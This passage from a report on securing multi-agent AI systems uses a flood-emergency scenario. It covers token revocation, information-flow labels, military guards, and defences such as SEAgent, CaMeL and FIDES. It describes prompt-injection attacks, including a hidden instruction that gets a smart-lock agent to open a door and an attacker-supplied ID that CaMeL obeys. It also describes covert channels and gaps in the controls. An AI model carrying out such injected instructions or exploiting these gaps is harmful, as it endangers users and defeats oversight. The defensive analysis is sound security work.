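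Agents that operate a website by clicking on it are harder to control. South warns that they bypass the checks on direct requests between programs, and that the website can hardly distinguish them from the account holder. The emergency service should not let the vehicle agent work through the remote operator's screen, because the road system would record all the agent's actions as the operator's decisions.

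A separate enforcement point can also fail. Muruaga's gateway refuses every action if it cannot reach the log. That is sensible for a bank transfer, but if the flood cut the connection to the log, the vehicle agent could not reroute ambulances even on open roads. The service could keep a temporary log at the dispatch centre for detours on open roads and still refuse closed-road clearances until it could reach the main log again.

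### Withdrawing authority in mid-task

Someone may need to take authority back before a task ends. South describes this as largely unsolved, especially for tokens that agents can restrict and pass on without contacting the issuer. If the duty manager cancels the coordinator's token, the issuer may not know which other agents hold copies of it, and an enforcement point that checks only signatures and expiry times will keep accepting those copies.

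Suppose an agent that makes a call every two seconds receives a one-hour token at 21:00. The manager cancels the token at 21:10, but the message never arrives, so the agent could make another 1,500 calls before the token expires. South recommends limiting the number of uses as well as the time. With a limit of 20 uses, the agent could make at most 20 more calls if the enforcement points share a count. Even 20 is too many if the calls are dangerous, so a closed-road clearance should work only once and require a fresh check at the road system.

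Organisations can also send cancellations to every system that accepts the token. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such security notices almost immediately. It helps only if the receiving systems support it and are online.

Cancelling one task should not stop another that uses the same agent. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records who has delegated authority to whom. Cancelling one delegation removes an agent's access only if no independent chain of delegations still authorises it. If the vehicle agent is helping with both the flood and a motorway crash, the manager could end its work on the flood while it continues to help with the crash. A helper agent whose only authority came from the coordinator would lose that authority when the manager shut the coordinator down. Each call still needs to identify its task, or the vehicle agent could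 use its authority for the crash to keep working on the flood.

Withdrawing approval does not undo work already under way. Zhou and Zhang note that a message may still be in a queue after somebody has withdrawn its approval, and that an agent may retry an operation without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded. If the connection drops while the defence liaison agent is requesting a flight, the agent should find out whether the armed forces received the request before sending another. The system should also recheck the officer's approval when a request leaves the queue.

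When a vehicle loses its clearance, stopping at once may be the most dangerous response. If the water rises after Ambulance 7 has entered Mill Lane, cancelling its clearance must not make it stop there. Before the journey, the remote operator should decide where the ambulance can still turn back and where it should carry on to higher ground. The road system must still allow either movement after the clearance ends.

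## How can information be kept from carrying authority across domains?

Narrower permissions alone would not have kept the ambulance out of Mill Lane, because the agents stayed within theirs. The failure happened because the word "immediate" passed from a medical message into the road form, where it took effect as a clearance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, makes the broader point that unsafe behaviour can come from what influences an agent, not only from the content it handles.

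Surapani and colleagues therefore want the enforcement point to consult a record of who passed authority to whom, and a record of where the content behind the call came from, at every tool call. Information-flow control uses the record of content, which the intersection rule does not use. It attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps it attached as programs copy or combine the data, and checks it before the data leave the system or set off an action.

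### Rules for secrets and for untrusted data

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised a rule to protect military secrets. A program may read data at or below its own clearance level, but may write only at or above that level. For example, a program cleared for secret files may read an unclassified map but may not write to an unclassified file, because it might copy a secret there.

Kenneth Biba reversed the rule to protect data from corruption. In his strict version, a trusted program may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted program may not write to a trusted file. He also described a milder version, in which a program may read anything but drops to the trust level of the least trusted data it has read. The milder version suits agents better, since an agent that could never read an outside email would be little use.

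Each rule would have prevented one of the two leaks during the flood. Bell and LaPadula's rule would have kept the woman's location from the armed forces, and Biba's would have kept an unconfirmed ranking out of the clearance field.

Dorothy Denning's lattice of 1976 covers data from several sources. It orders the labels so that any two have a single least strict label that is at least as strict as both, and combined data take that label. The labels need not be levels such as "secret". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also use lists of people:

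**Permitted readers of combined data = readers of A ∩ readers of B**

**Possible sources of combined data = sources of A ∪ sources of B**

Suppose clinicians and dispatchers may read the woman's ranking, while dispatchers and military officers may read a flood map. Only dispatchers may read a message that combines the two. If a member of the public supplied a depth reading for the map, the system must also treat the message as partly that person's work.

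Information can leak even when every label is correct. Facts that are harmless separately may reveal a secret together, and the combined label won't reflect this. Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that lattice-based controls do not cover covert channels, which are indirect signals such as how long a program takes to answer.

### Guards between military networks

Armed forces usually separate networks with different classifications and control the links between them with devices called guards. When a message leaves a secret network for a less secret one, a guard typically checks that it has an approved format, that each field holds a permitted value and that its markings allow release. The guard may also search for forbidden words and remove hidden data from files. Free text and images often go to a human reviewer. Messages entering the secret network pose less risk to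 secrecy, but the guard must still scan them for malicious software. Some links use hardware that can carry data in only one direction.

Guards work best with fixed formats. For example, if a secret network sends aircraft positions to a civilian control centre, the guard can check that each message contains only a call sign, a time and a position rounded to the nearest 10 km, and can delete any comments. An agent's sentences are much harder to check. A guard that blocks the word "casualty" would still let through "the woman at the farm is in a bad way". A label avoids this problem because it depends on the sentence's source rather than its wording.

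### The patient's location at the defence boundary

The emergency service could put a guard that reads labels between its defence liaison agent and the armed forces. The flight request would then go through these steps:

1. The triage agent reads the woman's record, and the system labels its ranking "medical, emergency service only".
2. The coordinator uses the ranking in a message to the liaison agent, so the message takes the same label.
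3. The liaison agent drafts a request that includes the woman's location. The guard finds the medical label, holds the request and shows its exact text to a medical approver.
4. The approver deletes the ranking, replaces the farm with a two-kilometre stretch of the lane, and releases the new text.
5. The military officer decides whether to send the aircraft.

Releasing restricted data in this way is called declassification. Zhou and Zhang distinguish it from endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. A clinician endorses the ranking by confirming it.

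Zhou and Zhang argue that trust in a source should depend on which decisions it may influence, as with the recipe website that may choose the ingredients but not the payment card. The same distinction applies to the flood:

| Source | What it may settle | What it may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking confirmed by a clinician | Which patient to collect first | Whether to use a closed road |
| Water gauge | How deep the water is | Whether an ambulance may enter |
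| Remote operator | Entry to Mill Lane | Release of patient data |
| Medical approver | Release of the location | Whether the aircraft flies |

A single scale from untrusted to trusted could not express this table. The clinician is highly trusted, yet has no authority over the road.

### How one record can label everything

Labels spread easily. Once the coordinator has received information from one patient's record, the system can't determine which of the coordinator's later messages depend on that information, so it labels them all. If the coordinator then sends the armed forces 50 routine questions about airspace, the medical approver has to release all 50. At 20 seconds each, that takes nearly 17 minutes and can cause approval fatigue.

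Researchers call this over-labelling "label creep". In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce it. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced the sensitive label or ran under it.

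Passing messages through intermediaries made the problem worse. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share of calls labelled was about five percentage points higher when every message went through a central agent than in an ideal layout, where agents that needed each other's results communicated directly. Direct links reduce the spread of labels but increase the number of connections to monitor.

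Using more agents also helped, because each had its own memory. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too. But labels still spread in the ideal layout, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation contained no language model and counted labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it can't show how much work a real system would lose.

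The emergency service, which has the central layout, could let the triage agent send rankings directly to the vehicle agent. The coordinator would then never receive medical data, and its 50 airspace questions would need no release. But the coordinator would also know less about the incident, and the service would have another link to govern.

### SEAgent

Under mandatory access control, an administrator's rules bind every user and program, and the owner of a file can't waive them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents through a system called SEAgent.

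An administrator first labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are trusted and personal. Agents and reference databases also get labels. As the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the information they pass to one another. Before each tool call, it compares the path leading to that call with its rules. One rule is roughly:

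**Unverified agent → any steps → tool above low sensitivity = deny**

Ji and colleagues demonstrate this rule in a simulated smart home. A search agent from an outside supplier contains a hidden instruction to send the smart-lock agent a request to open the front door. The search agent can't use the lock, but the trusted lock agent can and would carry out the request. SEAgent traces the request to the unverified agent and blocks the request.

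The researchers also tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, the simulated tasks used to test Bounded Agents, and on API-Bank, a set of tasks that each use one or more tools.

| Result | Unprotected agent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank, one tool | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank, two tools | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Correct tool calls, API-Bank, three or more tools | 66.7% | 77.8% |
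| Correct tool calls, API-Bank, overall | 73.0% | 68.3% |

SEAgent also blocked every attack in an extended version of InjecAgent. When attackers planted instructions in a reference database, about 50% to 80% of the attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm.

Accuracy on tasks with two tools fell by about a third, though Ji and colleagues call the overall loss of accuracy modest. The memory component may have caused most of the two-tool drop. In a reworked version of the tasks that did not use it, accuracy with two tools fell only from 79.3% to 71.3%.

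SEAgent's perfect score against attacks is limited evidence of its security, because the researchers wrote rules for the kinds of attack they were testing and labelled the tools themselves, with help from a language model. The labels also caused false alarms. SEAgent twice stopped an agent that had consulted Wikipedia from recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would end these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use it to influence medical records.

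SEAgent has several other limits that matter for an emergency service. It allows any call that matches no rule. Its labels are fixed, so it can't raise a ranking's label when a clinician confirms the ranking. A user who receives a warning can choose to always allow the same pattern, so a dispatcher might permanently let information pass from the hospital to the armed forces. The researchers tested attacks between agents only as a case study. They ran their multi-agent test of task completion without labels or rules, so it doesn't measure how enforcement would affect the results.

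SEAgent's published rules would probably not have kept the ambulance out of Mill Lane, because they check for unverified sources and the triage agent was a verified part of the service's own system. The service would have to add a rule against ever using a medical ranking to fill in the clearance field.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading outside text. One language model writes the plan from the user's request alone, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to it. A second model processes outside text but has no tools. A program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

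Untrusted information may still change a detail of an action even when the agent follows the correct plan. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asked CaMeL to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. An attacker's message supplied a different ID, and CaMeL followed the correct plan but gave access to the wrong person. A rule could block the attack by rejecting any ID from an unverified message, but it would also block the homeowner's genuine request.

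The separation can also prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system, completed 59. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, so the figures may understate what CaMeL can do.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES so that fewer tasks fail. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them, so an instruction hidden in them never reaches the model and the conversation keeps its label. If the model needs a fact from the emails, a separate model without tools can answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

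With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that would have broken them. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking. The middle column is for a simpler agent that enforces the rules but doesn't hide data in variables.

| Area | No rules | Rules, nothing hidden | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
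| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks on average than the simpler agent with rules. But it completes only about 50% of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with about 84% for an agent with no rules. Some of this loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent. Better models also recover some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and newer models may do better.

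The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This makes the test clear, but an organisation can't know in advance which fields attackers will choose.

Even when an answer is limited to one word, the system must check who is entitled to give it. FIDES can let a yes or no from an untrusted source influence an important action, because one word has little room for a hidden instruction. Zhou and Zhang object that a "yes" to "is this draft approved for external release?" could still send confidential data out of an organisation. At Mill Lane, a single word was enough to send the ambulance into the water, which supports their objection.

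FIDES covers only direct flows of data. If the liaison agent requests a surveillance flight only when somebody is badly hurt, the request reveals an injury even if it contains no patient data. Costa and colleagues consider a stricter guarantee impractical because it would essentially prevent an agent from contacting outsiders after reading anything secret.

### Can newer methods reduce the cost?

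Some newer methods try to remove labels that are no longer needed. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs contributed to an agent's output and keeps only their labels. In an AgentDojo test, it removed more unnecessary labels than seven other methods, although its lead over the closest (38.3% removed) was not statistically significant. It let no attacking call past the rule against untrusted data. But a wrong estimate could remove a label that is still needed, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

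*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output contains about each source. A message that revealed only the number of patients might then need less protection than one that named them. The medical approver would still have to set the limit, because even a small amount of information can be sensitive.

Enforcement doesn't always reduce the number of completed tasks. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that its data-flow rules raised average task success on AgentDojo by 12.7% and reduced successful attacks by 23.7%, although they also blocked some safe actions by one model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL without a separate planner.

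Two other systems handle messages between agents, which matter most for leakage across domains. Zhou and Zhang describe multi-CaMeL, which sends trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels. At Mill Lane, "immediate" would then have reached the vehicle agent as data about a patient. In tests reported in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), the second system securely completed 1,607 of 2,240 tasks under attack, and no attack succeeded. How much it hinders ordinary work is unclear. With no attacks, it securely completed 88 of 120 tasks and the unprotected agent managed only 9, which suggests that the test setup suited the unprotected agent badly.

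### When secure systems become insecure together

Connecting the systems used in different domains can create a leak even if each system protects its own secrets. The standard test of secrecy is non-interference, which requires that what people without clearance can see does not depend on what people with clearance do. In *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, McCullough (1988) showed that two systems can each pass a test of this kind but fail it when joined.

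Suppose a hospital and the armed forces each run a system that handles secret messages. At midnight, each system publishes whether it has handled an odd or even number of them. While the systems are unconnected, each sends a random number of messages, so its answer reveals nothing about what staff have entered. Engineers then connect the systems so that they send messages only to each other, and only hospital staff enter new ones. If the systems exchange six messages and a nurse enters one patient alert, the hospital's system has handled seven messages and publishes "odd", while the armed forces' system has handled six and publishes "even". Anyone who compares the answers can tell that hospital staff have entered an alert.

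In this example, the random messages no longer hide anything because both systems count the same ones. Testing either system separately would not have revealed the problem.

Secure systems can remain secure when connected, under certain conditions. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference holds when systems are joined without feedback, meaning that nothing a system sends can affect what it later receives. They also gave a method for joining systems with feedback. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes a stricter property called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about secrets. Connecting systems that all have this property produces a combined system that also has it.

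Most agents depend on feedback because they send queries and then act on the results. The emergency service could make the link from the hospital to the armed forces one-way, but the triage agent would then never receive the surveillance flight's findings.

Restrictiveness would allow two-way links, but every component would need a proof that it has the property, which FIDES does not provide. FIDES's guarantee covers only direct flows and assumes that the language model always gives the same answer to the same input. Two FIDES agents, one at the hospital and one with the armed forces, could therefore each meet that guarantee and still reveal a secret through the timing or order of their messages. The service would have to test them together, with the guard in place, before relying on either.
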